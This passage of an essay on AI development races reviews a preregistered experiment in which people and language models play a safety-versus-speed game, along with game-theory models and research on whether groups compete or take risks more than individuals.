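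At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, so the only reason to play Unsafe is fear (P − S), which falls from 21.8 points at 60 per cent to 1.4 at 90. At 60 per cent, a player choosing between these two strategies should play Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, compared with 3 per cent sure at 90. If people reasoned this way, they would play Safe far more often in the 90 per cent version.

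### The planned tests failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. Registration matters because researchers who search their data afterwards can nearly always find some pattern, and some of those patterns arise by chance. The two main hypotheses were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict how often they played Unsafe.

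The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, even though raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the expected earnings from mutual racing by three quarters.

Participants first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, as a measure of their willingness to take risks. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe in the race. If the same is true of companies, replacing a bold executive with a cautious one might change less than expected. But the gambles were worth at most 1.40 pounds, so the choice is a crude measure of a person's attitude to risk.

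Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at lower risk. Participants in that version played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and in simple comparisons the difference from each of the other versions is statistically significant. But those comparisons treat the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The three versions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the participants at 10 per cent risk but 23 per cent at 60 per cent risk. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that allow for the pairing and control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

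Every version had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from rivalry. If the general payoff rule behind the game applied to a single company, each round would give 3 points for Safe and 4 for Unsafe, and the company would win the prize either way. Over nine rounds, always playing Safe would earn 127 points, while always playing Unsafe would earn an average of 122.4 at the lowest risk and much less at the higher ones. A lone player who calculated correctly would therefore never play Unsafe. Some people would probably do so anyway, out of curiosity or by mistake, but finding out how many would require a control group of lone players.

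### Patterns found afterwards

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how each choice depended on earlier events in the race. They had not registered these analyses, so the results are best read as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of playing Unsafe. A positive coefficient means more Unsafe play. The table compares their most detailed regression with the type they had registered to test risk preferences, which also includes most of the same factors.

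| Factor | Most detailed regression | Registered type of regression |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's last move was Unsafe** | +0.607 (p = 0.002) | +0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| **Each step ahead of the rival** | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| **Own first move was Unsafe** | +0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |
| **Own last move was Unsafe** | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

The rival's last move is the best-supported predictor of a player's choice. Its coefficient of 0.607 means that an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, so a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option would choose Unsafe about 65 per cent of the time. The coefficient is less than half as large in the registered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs,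 with two bold players in one race and two careful ones in another. But separate baselines could also hide real copying, because two players who copy each other end up behaving alike.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, being one step behind raises the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For a player who has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead is instead associated with more Unsafe play. The effect of position is also not statistically significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression without interactions between the factors, the effect is weak and in the opposite direction.

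The effect of being ahead or behind is also hard to separate from the effect of a player's character in this game. An Unsafe move advances a player half a step further than a Safe one, so players who are behind must have played Unsafe less often than their rivals, and so have been more careful up to that point. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two effects.

People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play Unsafe later. The coefficient is 0.291 and significant at the 5 per cent level when the regression leaves out everything that happened between the first move and the current one. When those events are included, the coefficient is smaller and only marginally significant. People who open with Unsafe may be inclined to play it throughout, or their early move may provoke a rival whose response keeps the race going. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their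 regressions can't establish causes, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

If the copying is real, it matters for AI policy in a way that the planned predictions would not have. A developer would respond to what it saw its rival do, so evidence that the rival had slowed down might be more useful than another warning about the size of the risk. Models in which developers assume that their rivals will never slow down rule this out. The experiment is compatible with a more hopeful view, though its players could see each other's moves perfectly, unlike real developers.

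### Strategies that copy the rival

The laboratory game comes from a model in *To regulate or not*, which Han wrote with three colleagues. The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy the successful ones. It has 100 virtual players, each following a fixed strategy. From time to time, one player compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to adopt the other's strategy if the other earned more. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. The model gives the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

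The original has three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same move every round. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, like tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the risk that an Unsafe player loses everything. If Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as Safe ones, two Unsafe players share the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two Safe players, so they do better than the Safe pair if 1.5(1 − p) > 1, or p < 33 per cent. The second threshold determines which strategy spreads when half of the rivals are Safe and half Unsafe. An Unsafe player takes the whole prize against a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one, while a Safe player gets half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Unsafe play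 therefore spreads if 1.5(1 − p)(1 + ½) > ½, or p < 78 per cent.

When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, there is a dilemma, since players would be better off if everyone were Safe but Unsafe play spreads anyway. Above 78 per cent, players choose Safe without regulation. Below 33 per cent, *To regulate or not* recommends against forcing players to be Safe, because they earn more by moving fast. This recommendation counts only what the players earn, so a regulator who also cared about harm to users or bystanders would start requiring safety at a lower risk.

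With more teams, the first threshold stays at 33 per cent but the second rises, to 88 per cent with three teams and 94 per cent with five. The more teams there are, the more likely that at least one is Unsafe and beats the rest. So in this model, additional rivals make safe behaviour harder to sustain without rules.

The new version uses the payoffs of the laboratory game and adds a fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which begins with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han added it because many participants had opened with Unsafe and then responded to what the other player did.

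The fourth strategy changes the analysis of the stag hunt. Against an Always Safe rival, it plays Unsafe once, gains half a step, and plays Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that single Unsafe move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and the player expects to earn 99.4 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. High risk therefore removes greed only for players who must play all Safe or all Unsafe. A player who can play Unsafe once, early in the race, still has much to gain against a trusting rival. The threat that a rival will copy the move deters such a player.

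A player can also earn more by coming second. At 90 per cent, a Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe rival stays half a step behind throughout the race and earns 16.6 points on average. The winner earns an average of only 11.8 because of the risk of a setback. Mainly for this reason, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium at 90 per cent. At 10 and 60 per cent, the only equilibria are the two strategies that begin with Unsafe.

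*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, with strong imitation of successful players, the model predicts Unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at 10 per cent risk, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90. Real participants played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. To fit these figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much weaker. In the original setting, a player has an 88 per cent chance of copying someone who earned one point more. In the best-fitting setting, the chance is only 62 per cent even when the other player earned 50 points more. The fitted model reproduces the rough pattern of the data, but it assumes that players respond only weakly to what they earn.

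### A setback for one, or for everyone

The largest difference between this game and the feared AI disaster is that the setback affects only the winner. A careful player who loses the race is safe in the game, but would not be if the hazard were shared.

*To regulate or not* examines what happens if a disaster caused by an Unsafe player also destroys some or all of a Safe rival's earnings. When the prize is worth much more than the earnings during the race, this changes little, because a Safe player who loses the race has earned almost nothing that a disaster could destroy. When those earnings matter more than the prize, the shared risk makes Unsafe play more common, because playing Safe no longer protects a player's earnings.

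If the same change were made to the laboratory game, a setback for the winner would also wipe out the loser's points. At 90 per cent risk, a Conditionally Safe player who stays just behind an Always Unsafe rival would then expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6. Racing at full speed alongside that rival would still yield an expected 6.8 points, so mutual racing would become an equilibrium at the highest risk as well. Tan's argument about shared disasters follows the same logic.

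The experiment doesn't show that people would race more if the stakes were shared. An Unsafe move could hurt the other player only by beating them to a prize of 2 pounds. Some of those who gambled with their own earnings might have hesitated to gamble with the other player's, and an executive has more to lose in a catastrophe than these players did. Adding a shared setback to the same game would be an easy way to test this.

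### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, repeats the experiment with large language models in place of people. It compares seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants in two-player races, and also runs races with three to five players.

A language model can return a valid move without keeping track of the game, so the researchers first tested whether one could do so. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of a race correctly only 37 per cent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 per cent. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. When the researchers replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q, the story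 around the game affected the model's moves if P meant Safe but not if Q did. The seven other models may well keep track better, but this test doesn't show that they do.

Over the first five rounds, humans played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate at 54 per cent, but its choices were only weakly related to the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while the human averages varied much less with the payoffs.

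People also varied much more than GPT-5-nano did. When the researchers sorted all the races by their sequences of moves and positions, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Averages from a population of identical models are therefore a poor substitute for an experiment with people, even when they match the human averages.

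Risk tolerance did not predict how humans played, but instructions about it strongly affected the models. Telling a model that its executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested. This probably reflects how readily the models follow a description of their role. If companies let AI systems make decisions for them, whoever writes the instructions could largely determine how much risk those systems take.

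The races with more players involved only the two small OpenAI models. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of rivals grew, and the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Each combination of model, risk and number of players had only ten races, and no two-player races were run in the same way for comparison.

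Adding players also changed the payoffs. In each round, the players share a benefit of 4 points, and every Safe player loses 1 point. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point per round in a two-player race, nothing in a four-player race, and loses 0.2 in a five-player race. Mutual safety therefore becomes less rewarding as the benefit is split more ways, regardless of what players expect their rivals to do. The instructions also grow longer, which can affect a language model. These results can't test the prediction that more teams make safety harder to sustain. A better test would adjust the payoffs so that mutual safety was worth the same to each player in every race.

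### No race between teams

Each company in these experiments was one person or one model, so the experiments all test individual decisions. There appears to be no AI race experiment that compares teams with individuals. The closest is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 sessions held between 2020 and 2024, in which teams most often had two or three members. At least 39 of the sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, a more relevant group than the usual online volunteers. But a game played by teams can't isolate the effect of deciding together unless individuals also play it under the same conditions.

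The existing race would suit such a comparison well. Three people could play each company together and agree on every move, each paid the same as in the individual version. The 90 per cent version would be the most informative. If teams simply compete harder than individuals, they should play Unsafe more than 56 per cent of the time in that version. If they come closer to the predictions of game theory, as Charness and Sutter conclude from other games, they should race more than individuals at 10 and 60 per cent but hardly at all at 90.

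## Whether groups compete harder than individuals

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1980s, though in much simpler games than an AI race. The social psychologist John Thibaut named the tendency of groups to compete harder the "discontinuity effect", because groups are often hostile to each other even when their members are friendly. Psychologists mostly attribute the effect to fear and greed, while many economists think groups are better at working out which choice benefits them most. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for a prisoner's dilemma played once, but to different predictions for a lasting rivalry.

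### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, two students or two groups of three play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The experimenter explains the payoffs, and each group discusses the options and agrees on a choice. In some versions, the two sides can also talk to each other first. Each side then chooses without knowing the other's choice.

In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) used a very simple version of this design with 398 undergraduates at Southampton. The table shows the credits that one side could earn in the basic game. Each member of a group expected the full amount, so a group of ten did not have to split one person's earnings.

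| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 60 | 20 |
| **Compete** | 80 | 40 |

In this game, competing earns 20 credits more whatever the other side does, so the incentives from greed and fear are equal. 43 per cent of the individuals competed, compared with 69 per cent of the people who believed they belonged to a group. Participants in the group condition never spoke to their fellow members. Each chose alone, believing that a majority vote among about ten students would decide the group's choice.

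The most thorough evidence comes from *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003), which combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals. Groups were generally more competitive, and four features of the experiments were each associated with the size of the difference.

| | Larger gap | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour of the other side** | It chooses freely, or always cooperates on the experimenter's orders | It reciprocates on the experimenter's orders |
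| **Decisions within a group** | Members decide together | Members decide separately |
| **Free communication** | Allowed | Not allowed |
| **Conflict of interest** | Severe | Mild |

When a group competes against an opponent that always cooperates, greed is a more likely motive than fear, because the group has little to fear. If the opponent reciprocates, a group that takes advantage of it soon faces retaliation, and the difference in competitiveness between groups and individuals is smaller.

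More surprisingly, the gap between groups and individuals grows when they can communicate, even though talking usually helps people to cooperate. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, explain that talking helps individuals more because groups tend not to believe other groups' promises. Suppose talking reduced competition from 50 to 20 per cent among individuals, but only from 70 to 55 per cent among groups. Both would compete less, yet the gap would grow from 20 to 35 percentage points. A larger discontinuity effect therefore doesn't always mean more competition.

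### Sharing a room and sharing a decision

Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, wanted to know what makes three people behave like a group. They had two sets of three students play ten versions of a prisoner's dilemma under one of five conditions. In four of the conditions, each student played against one student from the other set:

- The three students sat in separate rooms but shared their earnings.
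- They sat in the same room but could not talk.
- They had to discuss their choices with one another.
- They had to agree on their choices.

In the fifth condition, each set played as a single group. Students who had to agree cooperated as little as these groups did. Students in the other three conditions cooperated more, even when they had discussed their choices at length.

Insko and colleagues concluded that people need a consensus rule to become a real group. That seems too strong, since the Southampton students competed more without having to agree with anyone. But the students believed that a vote would bind them all to one choice, so a binding joint decision may matter more than how members reach it. If so, executives who consult one another but run their own departments may be less competitive than executives who must settle on one policy.

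This result doesn't necessarily count against requiring a board to agree before it releases a product. Under that rule, a board that can't agree usually holds the product back, whereas the students had to agree on one of two moves, neither of which was a default. One cautious director therefore has more influence than one cautious student had.

### Fear and greed apart

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can compete out of fear or greed, so the game alone can't show which motive affects groups more. In a 2011 working paper described by Kugler and colleagues, Garza, Becker and Kugler compared it with two other games. In the stag hunt, fear is the only reason to compete. In Chicken, the worst result comes when both sides compete, so a player who expects the other to compete should give way, and greed is the only reason to compete. Groups competed more than individuals in both games, by similar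 amounts, and the gap was larger in the prisoner's dilemma. Either motive therefore seems enough to make groups compete more than individuals, and having both seems to widen the gap.

The stag hunt matters most for AI, because a dangerous enough race can have the same structure. If Garza and colleagues are right, groups of decision-makers could race in cases where individuals would hold back, only because they trusted their rivals less. But Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals, and earned more, in six coordination games, in which players do well only if their choices match. In a stag hunt run by Charness and Jackson, the group's voting rule affected whether it chose the safer option or the one that could pay more. It is therefore unclear whether a board would be better or worse than a founder at escaping a race that nobody wants.

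The dictator game removes fear as a motive, because one side divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever it gets. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found that groups of three gave away less than individuals, which looks like greed. Cason and Mui had earlier found that pairs tended to give more. Kugler and colleagues suggest that anonymity explains the difference. Cason and Mui's pairs talked face to face and walked to the front of a room to collect their money, while Luhan and colleagues' groups communicated by computer. Group size could also explain the difference, but the comparison suggests that groups are greedier when nobody can see who made the choice.

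### What members do to one another

Anonymity may also explain part of the effect in the prisoner's dilemma. A majority vote hides who wanted to compete, and groups that decide by majority vote are more competitive than groups whose members choose separately. But anonymity probably can't explain the whole effect. When Insko and colleagues required students to agree on a choice, each student still faced a single opponent, yet they competed more than students who had only discussed their choices. They may have felt less responsible, though, because two other people had approved the choice.

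Members can also encourage one another to be selfish. Morgan and Tindale found that when only one member of a group wanted to compete, the group competed more than half of the time, even though that member would have lost a majority vote. Robert and Carnevale studied the ultimatum game, where one side proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other side refuses. The group's offer was closest to what its most competitive members wanted. When members later played alone, their offers stayed low, so the discussion had probably changed what they wanted or what they thought they could get away with. These results suggest that one very aggressive director could make a developer more competitive.

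But encouragement can't be necessary, since the Southampton students competed more without hearing from their groups. They may have felt they owed it to their fellow members to compete. The best evidence for such a norm comes from people prone to guilt. According to Wildschut and Insko, they compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when they play for a group and have its interests in mind. Selfishness and anonymity don't easily explain why proneness to guilt would have opposite effects in the two settings. Pinter, Insko and colleagues also found, in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, that leaders accountable to their group were more competitive than individuals.

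If this norm operates in companies, hiring conscientious people may not be enough to prevent a race. An engineer who would feel guilty about harming a stranger might feel just as guilty about letting colleagues down. Motives other than profit may restrain a company when it is thinking about its users but make it compete harder when it is thinking about its rivals, although Askell and colleagues think such motives will rarely push against safety.

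### When one side has more power

AI developers rarely have equal power. Wildschut and Insko also tested whether the discontinuity effect depends on the two sides being equally powerful, using two more versions of their game. In one, the stronger side had twice as much influence over the weaker side's earnings as the weaker side had over the stronger side's. In the other, the stronger side had twice as much control over its own earnings as the weaker side had over its own. The table shows the percentage of participants who competed.

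| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal power** | 43% | 69% |
| **More control over the other side's earnings** | 84% | 87% |
| **Less control over the other side's earnings** | 65% | 68% |
| **More control over own earnings** | 74% | 75% |
| **Less control over own earnings** | 54% | 74% |

Across all versions, 74 per cent of group members and 63 per cent of individuals competed, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). Stronger players were more likely to compete than weaker ones (80 per cent against 65 per cent), whether they played for themselves or for a group. On these figures, being ahead could affect a developer's behaviour at least as much as being run by several people rather than one.

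Wildschut and Insko found no significant difference between the versions, and conclude that the gap between groups and individuals doesn't depend on power. But the gap was 26 points when power was equal and averaged 7 points when it was unequal. With about 40 people in each cell of the table, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Most individuals among the stronger players also competed already, which left little room for groups to compete more.

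The payoffs can explain the stronger players' behaviour. In the equal game, each side earns 20 credits more from mutual cooperation than from mutual competition. In both unequal games, the weaker side still gains 20 from mutual cooperation, but the stronger side gains nothing. For example, a side with more control over the other's earnings gains 20 credits by competing and loses 20 if the other side competes too, so it has no material reason to prefer mutual cooperation. A developer with a large lead may likewise see little benefit in mutual restraint, unless it is worried about a shared disaster.

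Wildschut and Insko emphasise the wish to win, meaning the wish to earn more than the other side. On seven-point scales, group members rated this wish about 0.9 points higher than individuals did. The difference was 0.7 for the wish to earn as much as possible and 0.4 for distrust. Wildschut and Insko estimate that the stronger wish to win accounts for about 11 percentage points of extra competition, the entire average gap between groups and individuals. But participants rated their reasons just after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

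Distrust explains less of the gap between groups and individuals, at least in this experiment. Before choosing, participants also rated how honest and trustworthy they expected the other side to be. The gap was largest in the game with equal power, even though group members there rated their opponents no lower than individuals did.

### Hostile, or just better at the game?

Charness and Sutter conclude that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of game theory. If so, groups may compete more in a prisoner's dilemma played once simply because their members understand it better. Kugler and colleagues point out that members can pool what they know and correct one another's errors. Better understanding would also explain why one member could persuade a whole group to compete, since that member could use the payoff table to show the others that competing earns more.

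Games that involve neither trust nor hostility suggest that groups reason better than individuals. In the guessing game, players choose a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects others to guess at random should choose about 33, but if everyone reasons like this, 22 is better, and so on down to 0. Groups and individuals choose similar numbers in the first round. After that, groups move towards 0 faster, and larger groups move faster than smaller ones.

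The economists think groups are cleverer than individuals, and Kugler and colleagues also think that discussion makes groups more selfish. They accept that groups expect other players to be greedier. The disagreement is over whether groups pursue their own interest more accurately or want to beat the other side even when that leaves them worse off. The table shows where the predictions differ.

| | If groups are more hostile | If groups see better what pays |
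|---|---|---|
| **One round** | Compete more | Compete more |
| **Many rounds, with a rival that can retaliate** | Compete more | Cooperate more, once they learn that it pays |
| **Winning costs more than it earns** | Pay to win | Keep the money |
| **A contest where people tend to overspend** | Overspend more | Overspend less |

Most of the evidence for the discontinuity effect comes from prisoner's dilemmas, where competing in a single round earns a player more than cooperating would and also puts them ahead of a cooperative opponent. To separate these two motives, psychologists added a third option, which sacrifices some of a player's own earnings to get further ahead of the other side. Groups chose it more often than individuals did, which suggests that groups care more about beating the other side. But partly because it cost them money, groups were reluctant to choose it until they had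 some experience of competing, which AI developers have had for years.

### Rivals who meet again

Repeating the game can change which choice earns more. Suppose that the basic Southampton game has an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and that the other side cooperates until someone competes, then competes in every later round. A side that always cooperates expects to earn 300 credits. A side that always competes expects to earn 240, with 80 in the first round and 40 in each later one. With these payoffs, cooperation is more profitable whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent. A group that only cared about its earnings should therefore cooperate, and a group that calculates well should learn this sooner.

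This is roughly what Kagel and McGee found in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016). Two-person teams cooperated less than individuals at first, as the discontinuity effect predicts, but soon cooperated more. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games* (2022), Cooper and Kagel studied games with no fixed end and found that teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals. They also tested whether having a teammate was enough to cause this difference. Participants with a "silent partner", who shared the game but had no say in it, behaved much like individuals. The difference came from talking and deciding together, as it had for Insko and colleagues, but here it made people more cooperative.

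Kagel and McGee's result doesn't fit textbook game theory, however. When players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The teams moved away from this prediction and towards the choices that made money.

In the centipede game, two players take turns either to stop the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass, which makes the pot grow but lets the other player take the larger share next. Theory predicts that the first player will stop at once. Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer found that groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals. This was closer to the theory, but it meant the groups gave up the chance of a much larger pot.

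The difference may arise because a player who takes the pot ends the game, so the other player can't retaliate. If so, the effect of group decisions on AI developers depends on what they believe about the future. Directors who expect to compete over many generations of products are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and may learn to cooperate. If they instead expect the first company to build a certain system to win everything, their situation is closer to the centipede game, and they may take the prize while they can. The people who most expect a decisive breakthrough would then be the least likely to benefit from deciding as a group.

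The evidence on communication also looks different in repeated games. Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, let opponents talk freely before a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Between 95 and 100 per cent of players cooperated in the first round, whether they were teams or individuals. This is hard to reconcile with Wildschut and colleagues' 2003 finding that free communication widens the gap between groups and individuals. The prospect of further rounds may have made promises easier to believe, although the players talked mostly about how much they could earn by cooperating and hardly mentioned punishment. When one side defected early, it usually had to compensate the other to restore cooperation. An agreement between developers might need to provide for such compensation, since one side will sooner or later break the agreement or seem to.

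### Contests and auctions

Spending on a race resembles a Tullock contest more than a prisoner's dilemma. In a Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning the prize equals its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its money back. If the prize is worth 100 and the other side spends y, a side that spends x expects to gain 100x/(x + y) − x. Its best choice is to spend until another unit of spending would add only one unit to its expected winnings. When both sides do this, each spends 25 and expects to gain 25 after subtracting its spending. If both spent 50, their combined spending would equal the value of the prize.

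In contest experiments, people regularly spend more than theory predicts. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2010), found that individuals overspent and groups spent substantially more than individuals. Roman Sheremeta's later review of group contests reports that overspending is common. But Sheremeta and Zhang, in an experiment cited by Kugler and colleagues, found that groups overspent less than individuals.

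The two experiments differ in who decided how much to spend. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, each member chose how much of their own money to contribute to the group's effort. Many contributed a lot, although a selfish member would have contributed little and let the others pay. In Sheremeta and Zhang's experiment, members agreed on a single amount. Belonging to a side in a contest may therefore make people spend more, while deciding together helps them notice that they are wasting money.

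*Experimental study of repeated team-games* (1996) gives some support to the first half of this explanation. Participants played 40 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to their own team at some cost to themselves. At first, they were more likely to contribute when they faced a rival team than in an otherwise identical game without one. Contributing is cooperative in a sense, but it benefits only one's own team.

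AI developers make both kinds of decision. Directors agree on a budget together, as Sheremeta and Zhang's groups did. Researchers choose for themselves how many hours to work and which checks to skip before a deadline, which is closer to the experiment by Abbink and colleagues. A company's staff could therefore compete hard even if its board does not. This is a conjecture until someone studies real companies, but it is a reason to study staff as well as directors.

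This is only a conjecture until someone studies real companies, but it suggests looking at staff as well as directors.

The evidence from auctions is similarly mixed. When several bidders compete for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is usually the one who has overestimated it most, and so often pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Cox and Hayne found that groups suffered from it more than individuals, but only when the groups had some experience and their members all had the same information. But in an experiment on company takeovers, Casari, Zhang and Jackson found that groups made better bids than individuals. Kugler and colleagues accept that groups can become less rational than individuals in highly competitive settings. The value of winning an AI race is also uncertain, so a leadership team whose members all share the same optimistic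 forecast could be especially likely to give up too much to win it.

### Teams of language models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry between teams affects cooperation among AI agents. Six copies of the same small language model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, there were no teams. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other. In the third, agents played both teammates and opponents. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

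| | No teams | Opponents only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the third condition, but mainly with their teammates, whom they met in 6 of the 15 matches. Tonini and Galke had also changed the agents' goal from the highest personal score to the highest personal and group score. Two teammates who cooperate earn six points for their team, compared with five if one defects and two if both do, so agents that cooperated with a teammate were partly following instructions. When agents in teams met only opponents, Phi4 agents cooperated less than they did without teams, and Cogito agents cooperated more, although Cogito also understood the game least well. Every agent chose its own moves, so the experiment tests the effect of belonging to a team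 but not the effect of making decisions as a group.

### From students to developers

The participants in these experiments have little in common with the directors of an AI company. Wildschut and Insko's participants were 19 years old on average and mostly women. They had one minute to make a single choice on behalf of a group that would never meet, and the stakes were credits they could exchange for a reward. A board has months to decide and experts to advise it. Billions of dollars are at stake, and the directors know they will face the same rivals next year.

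Researchers have found the effect among Dutch and Japanese participants as well as British undergraduates playing matrix games, and also in people's daily diaries and in experiments where groups traded folded paper figures for money. The effect is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one kind of experiment, although none of these groups ran a company.

The four features that Wildschut and colleagues identified in 2003 give a rough idea of what to expect from AI developers. Boards make joint decisions, and the conflict of interest is severe if the first developer takes most of the market. Both features should widen the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals. Developers also respond to one another's releases, which should narrow the gap, and the conflict of interest would be milder for those who believe they share a hazard. Executives can talk to their rivals, but experiments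 have produced conflicting results on the effect of communication. Nobody has measured any of these features in AI companies, so they can't be combined into a prediction.

Repetition probably matters most, because it reversed the effect in Kagel and McGee's experiment. But their players could see exactly what the other side had done. A developer that cuts its safety tests can hide the cuts for months, and its rivals can't respond to cuts they don't know about. Unless developers can check each other's testing, a long rivalry may give a group little more reason to cooperate than a single round would.

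The comparison between individuals and groups also fits companies imperfectly. In the laboratory, an individual plays for herself. A founder who controls an AI company decides alone, but on behalf of employees and investors, so she may feel the same duty to her own side as a member of a group does. If so, replacing her with a board would change less than one would expect from the laboratory gap between groups and individuals. The nearest laboratory equivalent to such a founder is a leader who chooses for a group, and that leader's behaviour may depend on whether the group can hold her to account.

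## Whether groups are less cautious about risk and harm

A group that competes hard against its rivals may still be careful when it decides how long to test a system or what chance of failure to accept. Groups might make such decisions worse than individuals do, either by taking greater risks with their own interests or by caring less about harm to outsiders. The evidence for the second is much stronger.

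### From the risky shift to group polarisation

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students written dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a new company that might fail. Each student stated the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should accept, and then small groups discussed the dilemma until everyone agreed. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average. Psychologists, many of whom had expected committees to be timid, called this the "risky shift".

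The name was misleading, because discussion made groups more cautious on some dilemmas. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found similar shifts in opinions unrelated to risk. French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and those who were cool towards Americans became cooler. Psychologists now call this pattern group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group's average opinion further towards the side it already favoured.

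Suppose the five directors on each of two boards rate a proposed release from −5 (certainly delay) to +5 (certainly release). The table gives invented ratings of the kind polarisation would produce.

| | Before discussion | Average | After discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious board** | −4, −3, −2, −1, +1 | −1.8 | −4, −4, −3, −3, −1 | −3.0 |
| **Bold board** | +4, +3, +2, +1, −1 | +1.8 | +4, +4, +3, +3, +1 | +3.0 |

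The directors on each board end up closer to one another, so polarisation doesn't mean that a group splits into camps. But the gap between the two boards widens from 3.6 points to 6.0.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that when a group leans towards delay, its members mostly know reasons for delay, and each hears new ones from the others. The other is that people like to be at least as committed as their colleagues to whatever the group values, so they adjust their positions when they learn what the others think. A developer could weaken the first process by asking someone to present the opposing case, and the second by collecting written opinions before the meeting.

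Polarisation makes the choice of board members more important, because discussion exaggerates whatever leaning they bring. It gives no general reason to expect a board to be more reckless than a founder. The classic experiments also asked students to advise a fictional engineer, so the participants had no personal stake in the outcome.

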